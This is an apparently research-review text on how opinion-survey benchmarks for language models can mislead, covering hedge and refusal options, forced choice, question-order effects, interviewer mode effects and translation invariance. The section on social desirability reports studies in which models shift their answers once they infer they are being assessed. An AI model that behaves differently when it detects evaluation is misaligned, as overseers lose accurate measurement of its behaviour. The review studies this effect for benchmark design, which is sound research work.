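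When the last substantive option in an OpinionQA question is a hedge, such as "Neither" or "About the same", Santurkar and colleagues give it the average value of the other options. For example, "Very good", "Very bad" and "Neither good nor bad" become 1, 2 and 1.5. This scoring is reasonable for a person whose view is in between, but not for someone who has no view.

A Pew question on whether it is acceptable for white people to darken their skin for a Halloween costume has four options from "Always acceptable" to "Never acceptable", followed by "Not sure". A benchmark that gives "Not sure" a place on this scale treats uncertainty as an opinion. If it counts "Not sure" as a hedge, the answer falls between "sometimes" and "rarely". If it scores the options by position, the answer becomes a stronger objection than "never".

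Choosing the middle option also keeps a model from scoring very low, because no answer is more than half the scale away. For the three options above, with distance divided by its maximum of 1, a model that always answers "Neither good nor bad" scores at least 0.5 however the public answers. A model that always answers "Very good" scores 0.8 if the public is 80% "Very good" and 20% "Very bad", but only 0.2 if those shares are reversed.

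Recent models do differ in how often they choose the middle. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the 2023–24 European Social Survey. They took each model's most common answer to a question over 20 attempts and scored it against each person's answer:

$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

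$R$ is the number of points on the answer scale. If people are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always picks the midpoint is on average 1.2 points from their answers and scores 0.76, while one that always picks the same end is on average 2 points away and scores 0.60.

The three highest scores in the study were 0.746 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.717 for Mistral Large and 0.705 for Claude Opus 4.6. Wightman and colleagues report that Mistral Large and one of the Opus models tend to give middle answers, but they name Opus 4.7 in the main text and Opus 4.6 in the appendix. Middle answers may therefore explain part of the high scores of Mistral Large and whichever Opus model they mean.

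To see whether this affected comparisons between groups, the researchers scored an artificial model that always answered at the midpoint. Groups that gave less extreme answers scored higher with it. But these differences did not match the main pattern, in which richer and better educated people were closer to the language models.

### Options that respondents never saw

OpinionQA gives models a "Refused" option that members of Pew's online panel do not see. Panel members can skip a question, and Pew's data files record the skip as "Refused". OpinionQA drops the "Refused" option before calculating the score.

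Dropping the refusal option hardly affects the public's distribution, since refusals were 1.5% of people's answers. Among the models, refusal rates were between 1.8% and 3.8% for the three text-davinci models and between 13% and 21% for the other six, although Santurkar and colleagues describe all nine rates as low. The six models with higher rates were probably not declining to answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the answers of such models were close to uniform, and a model that spread its probability evenly over four answers and "Refused" would have a refusal rate of 20%.

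Because of the rescaling, a model with 90% of its probability on "Refused", 6% on "Yes" and 4% on "No" gets the same distribution as a model that never refuses and puts 60% on "Yes" and 40% on "No".

In GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues give the model "Don't know" or "DK/Refused" as a lettered option on some questions but not others. "DK/Refused" is a label that combines two kinds of answer in a results table, so a respondent wouldn't choose it.

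The clearest mismatch is in a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The benchmark adds a fourth option, "Depends on the situation", and the Anthropic model put 67.3% of its probability there. But the question Pew's interviewers read out included only the first three answers. Pew Research Center's *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014) marks the fourth as "Volunteered", meaning interviewers recorded it when people gave it unprompted. In the 2013 survey, 1% of Americans and 15% of Russians did so. The Russian interviews were face to face, according to Pew Research Center's *Russia Morality Topline*.

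The human figures in the benchmark appear to leave out "don't know" and refusals but keep the volunteered answer. Durmus and colleagues report that 42.1% of Russians chose "morally acceptable". Pew's table gives 40%, with 4% in the "DK/Refused" column. The four remaining answers, including the volunteered one, add up to 95% rather than 96% because of rounding, and 40 divided by 95 is 42.1%.

The effect on the score can be large. The model put 0.8% on "morally unacceptable", which leaves 31.9% for the other two answers. If it split this between them in the same proportion as Americans did, its score with the American public would be about 0.31 with the volunteered answer included and about 0.65 with that answer removed from both distributions. The second figure assumes that removing the option wouldn't change the balance among the other three, which only a new run without it could check.

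"Depends on the situation" may also mean something different when it comes from a model. A Russian who volunteers it may approve of sex between engaged couples and disapprove of affairs. When Durmus and colleagues let the model continue writing, it chose the option and added that, as an AI system, it did not make moral judgments, so its answer worked more like a refusal. When they asked the model how someone from Russia would answer, the probability of "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9%, leaving at most about a quarter for "Depends on the situation".

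Volunteered answers also vary between countries for reasons other than opinion. In 2013, 24% of respondents in Poland said that the morality of abortion depends on the situation, compared with 20% in Italy and 0% in France. France was at 0% on seven of the eight moral questions and at 1% on the other. It seems unlikely that so few people in France thought it depends, so interviewers there may have recorded such answers differently or pressed people to choose one of the options.

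Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives a clearer case. In the 2025 survey, 26% of people in Israel volunteered the answer "Depends on the situation" when asked about abortion. The surveys in the United States and Australia, now mainly online, did not include that answer. If a benchmark used these results, a model that always gave it would score about 0.28 with Israelis and 0 with Americans under GlobalOpinionQA's formula.

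### Refusals and forced choice

Chat models often decline to take sides, so researchers have written prompts that press them to choose. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) examined this practice using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no middle option. Most earlier studies that gave the test to models had forced them to pick one of the four. The paper found that models answered differently without this pressure, that their answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice, and that the answers changed again when models could write freely.

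Those models are now old, but the format still matters. In 2026 tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, politically loaded terms made models switch sides more often in multiple-choice answers than in free text. Röttger and colleagues dropped questionnaires in *IssueBench* (2025), which measures the slant of what models write in response to realistic requests. This is closer to how people use models, but no poll has given the public the same task.

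Forcing a choice can also cause a disclaimer to be counted as an opinion. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, a model was asked how satisfied it was with democracy in "our country". It answered "Somewhat satisfied", although "Don't know/Refused" was an option, and then wrote that it was not a human being and did not really have opinions on the matter. A score based on the answer letter counts this as moderate satisfaction.

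The survey evidence on "no opinion" options doesn't show whether benchmarks should force a model to choose an answer. Krosnick and colleagues' results suggest that many people who say "don't know" could give a meaningful answer with more effort. But a model may decline because its developer trained it not to take sides, rather than from lack of effort. Pressing it then tests how firmly that training holds.

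Without strong pressure, some models don't give a valid answer to every item. Wightman and colleagues asked for a whole number on the survey's scale but didn't tell the models not to refuse. They asked each model 53 items, 20 times each, and counted invalid answers as refusals. To compare the models on the same questions, they excluded the eight items that at least one model had refused on all 20 attempts. The table gives the scores of seven of the models before and after the exclusion.

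| Model | Refusals | Score on all items the model answered | Score without the eight items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (high reasoning) | 11.2% | 0.614 | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.607 | 0.581 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0.717 | 0.708 |

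Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered seven of the eight excluded items, so the exclusion hardly changed its score. DeepSeek V4 answered every item at least once, but its score fell by 0.024 because its answers to the excluded items had been closer to the public's than its answers to the rest. Those items were excluded because another company's model had not answered them. GPT-5.2 rose from ninth to seventh place among the ten models, passing both versions of Mistral Medium 3.5.

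The exclusions also change what the benchmark covers. Most of the eight excluded items were about controversial topics or particular institutions, and four were among the questions that people most often left unanswered. Of the people surveyed, 14.9% did not place themselves on a left-right scale, and 13.2% did not answer how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. Every other question had a nonresponse rate below 10%. The restricted score therefore does not measure where the models stand on the left-right scale, which is one of the things people most want to know about them.

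Dropping people who don't answer causes a different problem when a model imitates individual respondents. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, created 5,441 artificial respondents to match the size of their sample from the American National Election Studies. They removed people's non-substantive answers question by question, which shrank the human sample by between 0.3% and 13.7%. The artificial respondents could choose only substantive options. On a question where 13.7% of people gave no usable answer, the model's distribution therefore includes opinions for the kinds of people who are missing from the human one. If those people would have leaned the opposite way from those who answered, as in the example of the filter, a model that imitated the whole sample perfectly would still score below 1.

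## Question order, interview setting and socially desirable answers

People answer a poll question as part of a longer questionnaire, and often an interviewer asks it. Most benchmarks ask a model each question on its own. Both the earlier questions and the interviewer can change the human answers that the model has to match.

### How an earlier question changes a later answer

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice president, Al Gore. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, recount the results, which David Moore had reviewed in 2002.

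| Position of the question | Clinton honest | Gore honest |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 68% |
| Second | 57% | 60% |

In Gallup's sample, the half asked about Clinton first rated him at 50% and Gore at 60%, while the half asked about Gore first rated Clinton at 57% and Gore at 68%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second, though both gaps compare answers from different halves of the sample. This narrowing is an assimilation effect, which *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* defines as an order that makes the answers to neighbouring questions more alike. An order that makes them less alike produces a contrast effect.

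An earlier question can bring to mind thoughts that people then use to answer the next one. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* gives an example from December 2008, when 88% of Americans who had just rated President George W. Bush's performance said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among those not asked about Bush first, 78% said so.

An earlier question can also change what people think the next one means. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a telephone experiment with 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho. Their answers about their state's economy changed when a similar question about the local economy came first. People who have just described their own area may take the second question to be about the rest of the state.

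Question order doesn't always affect answers. *Question order effects* (Höhne and Goerres, 2023) found no sign of an effect among 874 members of a German online panel, who answered two questions on political solidarity with reference to Germany and Europe.

### One question at a time

Asking a model each question separately keeps order effects out of its answers but not out of the reference distribution. Suppose a model matches the people who heard each question first, with 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore. If the reference comes from the people who were asked about Gore first, the model's 50% for Clinton is compared with 57%, and it scores 0.93 under OpinionQA's formula. If the reference comes from the other half, the model's 68% for Gore is compared with 60%, and it scores 0.92. Pooling the two halves doesn't solve the problem, because the reference for Clinton is then 53.5%, which is 3.5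 points above the figure for people asked about him first.

A researcher could give the model the earlier questions too, but this helps only if the model reacts to them as people do. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 843 Americans with eight fairly small models (7 to 14 billion parameters). The people and the models rated their support for affordable housing 2 miles and an eighth of a mile from home, on a four-point scale and in random order. People supported the nearer project less, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters.

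Among people, question order had no clear effect on this difference between owners and renters. In four of the models, it changed the difference significantly, by between 0.10 and 0.37 points. Qwen 2.5 14B was closest to people overall, with an average difference of 0.242 points. Based on the published shift, its difference was about 0.06 points when the near project came first and about 0.43 when the far one did.

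Cai and colleagues did not directly compare the models' shifts with the human shift, and they caution that their results don't show that models are more sensitive to question order than people. The 95% interval for the human shift runs from −0.169 to +0.235, so the true human shift could be as large as the smaller model shifts.

They also restored some of the questionnaire by putting the original survey's ten opening questions and a short true-or-false quiz about housing before the main questions. For Qwen 2.5 14B, this changed the effect of distance on support by 0.289 points, without a clear change in the difference between owners and renters. Mistral 7B completed only 171 of 720 sessions in this experiment. Just 29 sets of sessions were complete under every condition, all for Democratic respondents, so a longer questionnaire can also leave most of the groups out of the comparison.

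### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer proposed a more exact description of human order effects, the QQ (quantum question) equality. For two yes/no questions A and B, it is

$$p_{AB}(\text{yes},\text{no}) + p_{AB}(\text{no},\text{yes}) = p_{BA}(\text{yes},\text{no}) + p_{BA}(\text{no},\text{yes})$$

The left side is the share of people who give one "yes" and one "no" when A comes first, and the right side is that share when B comes first. If the two sides are equal, order can change how many people say "yes" to each question, but not how many give two different answers. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the two shares were 22.1% and 22.5%. Asking about Gore first raised trust in both men by 7 or 8 points, so the net shift was from two "no" answers to two "yes" answers.

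The equality follows from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory. The model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. Answering a question turns the arrow to the direction of the chosen answer, so the person starts the next question from a new position. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) found strong support for the equality in national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each. The quantum explanation is more controversial than the equality itself. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the conventional quantum formalism can't account for data such as Moore's without modification.

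An ordinary habit of repeating oneself can also satisfy the equality, as Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If $u$ and $v$ are the shares who say "yes" to each question when it comes first, the share giving two different answers is

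$$(1-r)\,[\,u(1-v) + (1-u)v\,]$$

Swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves this unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the question order. With $r = 0.44$, the formula's assumptions predict 60% for Gore and 58% for Clinton when each is asked about second, close to Gallup's results. They also predict larger order effects for pairs of questions whose results differ more, but Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship in their data (a correlation of 0.04).

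In July 2026, Kang used the equality to audit one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were survey pairs with the names changed (Tony Blair and Gordon Brown for Clinton and Gore), and five were new. Kang asked the first question and recorded the probability of each answer. He then inserted each answer into the conversation, asked the second question, and weighted the results by the probability of the first answer. He repeated this in the other order. For the 13 pairs whose answers were labeled A and B, he also swapped the labels and averaged the results. A pair passed if the probability of answering its two questions differently was within 0.02 in the two orders.

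Five of the 18 pairs passed and 13 failed, but both results are hard to interpret because the model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer. In 17 pairs, it gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points where Kang measured the probabilities.

A completely certain model can satisfy the equality trivially. In each order, its two answers either always match or always differ, so the share of differing answers is 0 or 1, and the equality holds whenever that share is the same in both orders. A model that answers "yes" to both questions in one order and "no" to both in the other therefore passes, even though changing the order reversed every answer. One of Kang's question pairs came close to this. In one order, the model said "yes" to both questions with a probability of 39% and "no" to both otherwise, and in the other order it always said "no" to both. The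 two answers always matched in both orders, so the pair passed.

The failures depended partly on the answer letters, and swapping A and B changed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs. For Clinton and Gore, the difference between the two shares was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other, an average of +0.18. The difference in the Gallup poll was −0.004. Telling the model to answer as an average American in the year of the survey helped little, since its answers to seven of the eight pairs tested this way were still nearly deterministic. The audit covers too few questions and models to show how models in general react to order, but it shows why researchers should check how spread out a model's answers are before using the equality to call them human-like.

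### A model's own earlier answers

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, November 2026) examined more models and separated the effect of the first answer from that of the first question. It used 22 models with downloadable weights, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and six yes/no questions about each of 120 things, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Pairing the questions in both orders gave 3,600 combinations. Armstrong prompted each model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, inserted "Yes" or "No" as its first answer, and measured how its answer to the second question changed.

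The table shows results for eight of the models. The last column gives the share of pairs in which a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely.

| Model | Average change in the probability of "yes" | Pairs that moved the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71 points | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17 points | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 points | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 points | 19% |
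| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 points | 36% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7 points | 47% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 15 points | 93% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 9 points | 48% |

A change in the opposite direction can be sensible, since someone who has called chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But logical consistency can't explain why models differ so much on the same questions, or why the prompt had such a large effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model in Kang's audit. When the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs that moved in the same direction rose from 12% to 81%.

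Armstrong also looked for the cause in the models' internal activity, which differs after "Yes" and "No" along a direction that is largely the same for every topic. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it. Human order effects supposedly depend on what a particular question brings to mind. In these models, the first answer leaves a fairly general trace of "yes" or "no", and the second question determines which way that trace shifts the second answer.

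The effect may be smaller in a real questionnaire, because the inserted answers include ones that a model would almost never give. Armstrong leaves the consequences for simulated surveys open, but the results suggest that restoring a poll's question order could make a comparison worse. In Gallup's poll, asking about Gore first raised trust in Clinton from 50% to 57%. If it instead lowered a model's figure from 50% to 43%, the model's score would fall from 0.93 to 0.86.

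### Interviewers and self-completion

People tend to give answers they expect others to approve of, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. It is usually stronger in front of an interviewer than on a form filled in alone. For example, someone may tell an interviewer that they vote regularly but admit online that they don't. Differences caused by how a survey collects answers are called mode effects.

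The two founding benchmarks draw on surveys conducted in different modes. OpinionQA uses the American Trends Panel, which is mainly online, while GlobalOpinionQA uses surveys with many in-person interviews.

Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries hold a socially approved view. An online survey in the first country finds 60%, while interviewers in the second find 70%. A model that gives the approved answer 70% of the time scores 1.00 with the second country and 0.90 with the first, although the approved view is equally common in both. No single correction would work everywhere, because the approved answer to a question about religion or homosexuality differs between countries. Comparing online surveys with interviews doesn't isolate the effect of social desirability either, because an interviewer also affects whether people hear or read the options and whether they can volunteer an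 answer.

### Socially desirable answers from models

A model's prompt can contain signs of an assessment, even though there is no interviewer. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new session for each batch. As the batches grew from one question to 20, GPT-4's scores for extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. Its average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 standard deviations.

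Salecha and colleagues concluded that the models inferred they were taking a personality test. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing such a survey had about the same effect as asking five questions at once, even when it received only one question. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because a model that receives several questions at once can also adjust its answers to one another.

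Agreement bias can't explain the whole shift, because reversing all the items reduced it to 0.54 standard deviations. If agreement were the only cause, the shift would have changed direction. But the models tested are now old, and personality items such as "I worry about things" have a more obvious favourable answer than most policy questions.

Chapala and colleagues looked for the same bias in the political opinions of their artificial American respondents. For nine questions, they labelled one end of the range of answers as socially desirable and measured how much closer to that end the models' answers were than people's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average gap was +0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, +0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B and +0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini.

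Chapala and colleagues tried several remedies from survey research. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, reduced the size of the gap by 0.064 for the smaller Llama and 0.043 for GPT-4.1-mini, but not for the larger Llama. Interviewers often reassure people that there are no right answers and that nobody will judge them, but a similar preamble increased GPT-4.1-mini's gap by 0.065. They suggest that asking for sincerity may have made the assessment more noticeable, though they did not test this.

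On all nine questions, the answer labelled desirable was also the more left-leaning one, so a positive gap could reflect a political leaning rather than social desirability bias. The questions on drug addiction and gender roles are cleaner tests because they divided left and right only weakly. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was +0.30 on drug addiction and −0.05 on gender roles, which is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right. The human answers may also contain social desirability bias, so they are not a neutral baseline.

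### Favourable self-presentation and trained positions

A model might choose the socially desirable answer because something in the prompt suggests it is being tested, or because its developer trained it to express that position in any setting. Researchers can't tell which from one poll question asked in one way.

Researchers could ask a base model and the chat model built from it the same questions, with and without a statement that someone will judge the answers. The invented figures below show how often each model would choose the approved answer under three explanations.

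| Explanation | Base, no cue | Base, cue | Chat, no cue | Chat, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained position | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Self-presentation learned in later training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Self-presentation learned from human text | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |

Real results could combine these patterns. Neither Salecha and colleagues nor Chapala and colleagues tested base models, so their studies fill only the chat half of the table. The success of third-person questions doesn't settle the question, because Chapala and colleagues give three possible reasons for it. Such questions may give the model fewer signs that it is being assessed, give it less reason to agree with the user, or switch it from playing a respondent to predicting one.

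Telling the model that a conservative panel will judge its answers would provide another test. The answers should move to the right if social desirability shapes them, but stay the same if they reflect a position learned in training. Questions on which the socially approved answer is not the left-leaning one would also help separate social desirability from political leaning.

Whether a benchmark should correct for the gap also depends on what causes it. If the gap appears only when the prompt suggests that the model is being assessed, it is an artifact of how the researcher asked. If it persists in every setting, users will get the same answers, and removing the gap from the score would hide a real difference between the model and the public.

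## Translation and comparison across countries

GlobalOpinionQA stores its questions in English, but most of the people whose answers it uses heard them in another language. Anyone who relies on its scores therefore assumes that every translation kept the question's meaning and that people in different countries use the answer options in the same way.

### Translations that change the question

The World Values Survey starts from an English master questionnaire, which research teams translate and pretest in each country. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, asked native speakers to compare the English text with the versions interviewers used. One English item reads "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer". In the Vietnamese version, the children suffer when a mother spends too much time working. People who don't object to mothers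 having jobs can agree with the Vietnamese version, because "too much" already implies excess.

A translation that changes how people answer lowers a model's score in the same way as an edited question. If 40% of people in Vietnam would agree with the English statement but 70% agree with the Vietnamese one, a model that perfectly predicted their answers to the English statement would score only 0.70 under OpinionQA's formula.

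The native speakers also found that the Hausa version asks about terrorism where the English asks about crime, and that the Mandarin version of one question leaves out the words "long-term care". The Russian reviewer objected that *domashnyaya khozyayka*, the phrase used for "housewife", means something like an owner who is at home, but it is an ordinary Russian expression for a housewife. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that interpreters can disagree about which differences are significant, so one native speaker's approval or objection is weak evidence.

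### Team translation and back-translation

The European Social Survey uses a team translation procedure called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two translators independently translate the English questionnaire into the same language. They then meet with a reviewer who knows how questionnaires work, compare the drafts question by question and agree on a joint version. An adjudicator decides anything the meeting left open and takes responsibility for the final text. The team tests the questionnaire on a small group before the real survey, and records problems and decisions for later waves and for other countries that use the language.

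The two translators' drafts are useful mainly where they differ, because a difference often means that the English is ambiguous or that one translator has added something. If one draft said "has a paid job" and the other "spends too much time working", the reviewer would have to check which matched the English.

In back-translation, an older check, another translator puts the translated questionnaire back into English, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This would probably have caught the Vietnamese error, since "too much time" would have reappeared in English. It is less likely to catch a problem that Kazemi and colleagues report in the Swahili questionnaire, which uses *imani*, a word that does not fully imply religion. A back-translator who guesses what a survey would ask may write "religion", which hides the problem. Word-for-word translations also tend to come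 back as good English, even if they sound strange to respondents. And because the researchers compare only the English versions, the check doesn't give them a better question in the other language.

### Measurement invariance

Even with a good translation, people in two countries can turn the same attitude into different answers. Survey researchers describe the relationship with a simple equation:

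$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{attitude}$$

A question's intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is at zero, and its loading is how much the expected answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. Individual answers also contain random error. Measurement invariance means that a question relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group or language compared. It has three levels, each adding a condition to the one before.

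| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which attitude | Only the general structure of the attitude |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average attitudes |

Suppose that people in two countries have the same average attitude, 4, and answer a question on a five-point scale. The loading is 0.5 in both countries, but the intercept is 1.0 in the first and 1.4 in the second. The average answers are 1.0 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.0 and 1.4 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.4. Metric invariance holds but scalar invariance fails, and the 0.4-point gap comes entirely from the intercepts. Under OpinionQA's formula, a model that reproduced the first country's answers exactly would score 1.00 for that country and at most 0.90 for the second. The formula divides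 the Wasserstein distance by the scale's range, 4, and subtracts the result from 1, and the distance is at least the 0.4-point difference between the averages.

A difference in loadings is harder to correct. If both intercepts were 1.0 and the loadings were 0.5 and 0.6, the gap would again be 0.4 points at an attitude of 4, but only 0.2 points at an attitude of 2.

Testing for invariance takes several questions about the same attitude, because a higher intercept and a stronger attitude have the same effect on the answers to a single question. With several questions, researchers can see whether a country's answers to one are higher than its answers to the others would predict. The usual method, multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, fits the equation to all the countries at once and checks how much worse it fits when the loadings, and then the intercepts, have to be equal. But if the loadings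 are equal and every intercept in one country is 0.4 points higher, the test attributes the whole difference to attitude. GlobalOpinionQA scores each question separately, so it doesn't include this kind of check.

### National differences in response style

Acquiescence can raise all the intercepts at once. If people in one country agree more readily with any statement, a set of statements that all point the same way will pass the test and still overstate the attitude there. Reverse-keyed items can reveal the problem.

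Countries also differ in extreme answering, the tendency to choose the ends of a scale whatever the question. Cross-national studies have often found more use of the end points in Latin America and more use of the middle in East Asia. If people in one country divide 10/20/40/20/10 percent over five options, and people in another divide 30/10/20/10/30 only because they prefer strong answers, both averages are 3 and comparing them shows no difference. But a model that matched the first country perfectly would score 0.85 with the second under OpinionQA's formula and 0.65 under GlobalOpinionQA's (with base-2 logarithms). Equal loadings and intercepts are therefore not enough for benchmarks that compare whole distributions.

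### The dispute over strict invariance

Questionnaires used in dozens of countries often fail invariance tests. A prominent example is the index of emancipative values, which the political scientist Christian Welzel created from World Values Survey questions about autonomy, equality, choice and voice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a test by Boris Sokolov, who found that the index lacks invariance across countries and cultural zones. Only the part about choice was equivalent across countries.

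Welzel's defence predates that test. Replying to a critic in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complained that researchers discard useful measures for lack of "internal coherence", even if the measures have strong "external linkages" with the things they should predict. *Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) adds a statistical argument that a main reason tests fail is that the scales have fixed end points, which mathematically produces non-invariance whenever countries have very different averages, even if everyone understands the questions the same way.

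An invariance test relies on correlations between answers, so it can register a difference between countries even when nobody has misunderstood the questions. For example, if half the people in one country accept divorce and the same half accept abortion, the correlation between their yes/no answers is 1. In another country, half accept divorce but only 5% accept abortion. Even if all of that 5% also accept divorce, the correlation is only about 0.23.

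Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject much of Welzel and colleagues' argument. The two groups disagree partly about what an index is. Invariance tests treat an attitude as the common cause of the answers, so the answers should be correlated. Welzel and colleagues instead treat the answers as parts that make up the index, just as owning a car and owning a fridge both count towards a measure of household wealth without having one common cause. Meuleman and colleagues reply that this choice needs more theoretical support and makes an index harder to validate. They also argue that checking an index against outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable.

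Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, take a position between the two. They agree that relying narrowly on one statistical test can mislead, but argue that an expected correlation may itself contain bias. For example, if people in some countries agree with almost everything, those countries will score high on any two sets of agree/disagree statements, and the two sets of scores will be correlated even if the attitudes are not. Part of their evidence comes from the choice index, the part of Welzel's measure that passed Sokolov's test. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, responded with a mathematical proof that differing averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

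Welzel's defence does little to support opinion benchmarks. His point about external linkages concerns how an index relates to other variables, whereas a benchmark compares the levels of the answers, and scalar invariance matters most for that use. The arithmetic argument is more relevant, because it means that a failed invariance test doesn't prove that a translation is bad or that people understood the question differently.

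### GlobalOpinionQA in Russian, Chinese and Turkish

Durmus and colleagues hoped that the language of a question would hint to their model whose opinions to express. They didn't have human translations of all the questions, so they had the model translate them into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and then answer them. Native speakers on the research team rated 100 translated questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.84 for Russian, 4.88 for Turkish and 4.62 for Chinese.

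The answers did not become more like those of the languages' speakers. Even in Russian, they remained closer to answers from the United States, Canada and some European countries than to answers from Russia.

One published example shows how translation can make a model's answers hard to interpret. In the survey, 57% of people in Turkey said that the government should be able to prevent people from publicly calling for violent protests. The model chose the same option when asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, but when asked in Turkish, it chose the opposite one, that people should be able to say such things. In the Turkish version, the option about the government says roughly that it "can prevent" such statements, while the other option still says what people "should be able" to do, so only the second is clearly an opinion about what ought to happen. Another translated question,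 about whether a rich family helps people get ahead, begins with a grammatical error. Translations can have a high average rating and still contain mistakes like these.

The experiment changed both the language and the exact content of the question, so the results could reflect translation errors, the way the model behaves in Turkish, or both. The finding of no movement is also ambiguous, because if Turkish moved the model 10 points towards Turkish opinion and a bad translation moved it 10 points back, the answers would look unchanged. In addition, people in Turkey answered the pollster's translation rather than the model's. Because the same model translated the questions and answered them, a phrase it misunderstood could distort both steps.

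Using the text that interviewers read out removes the extra translation. Kazemi and colleagues did this with 94 World Values Survey questions in 21 combinations of country and language, telling GPT-4o to answer as a citizen of the country. Its error rate was more than five times higher in the languages with the least online text than in those with the most. This gap is hard to interpret because an answer counted as an error if it differed from the national average by at least half of that average. An answer of 3 is an error when the average is 2, but an answer of 5 is not when the average is 8, so answers for countries with low averages are more likely to count as errors. The prompt also always named the country, so the results don't isolate the effect of language.

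### Five models in English, Spanish and French

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) tested whether translation explains the differences between languages. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large the 62 statements of the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. Each model answered every statement four times in each language, each time in a new session. The answers place each model on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

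The researchers first used the questionnaire's official translations. They then made new translations from the English text with DeepL, a machine translation system. For a third version, they paraphrased the questionnaire in all three languages by having DeepL translate it into German and back. The table shows how far each model's economic position in Spanish was from its position in English. Positive numbers mean the Spanish position was further right.

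| Model | Official translation | DeepL translation | Both languages paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

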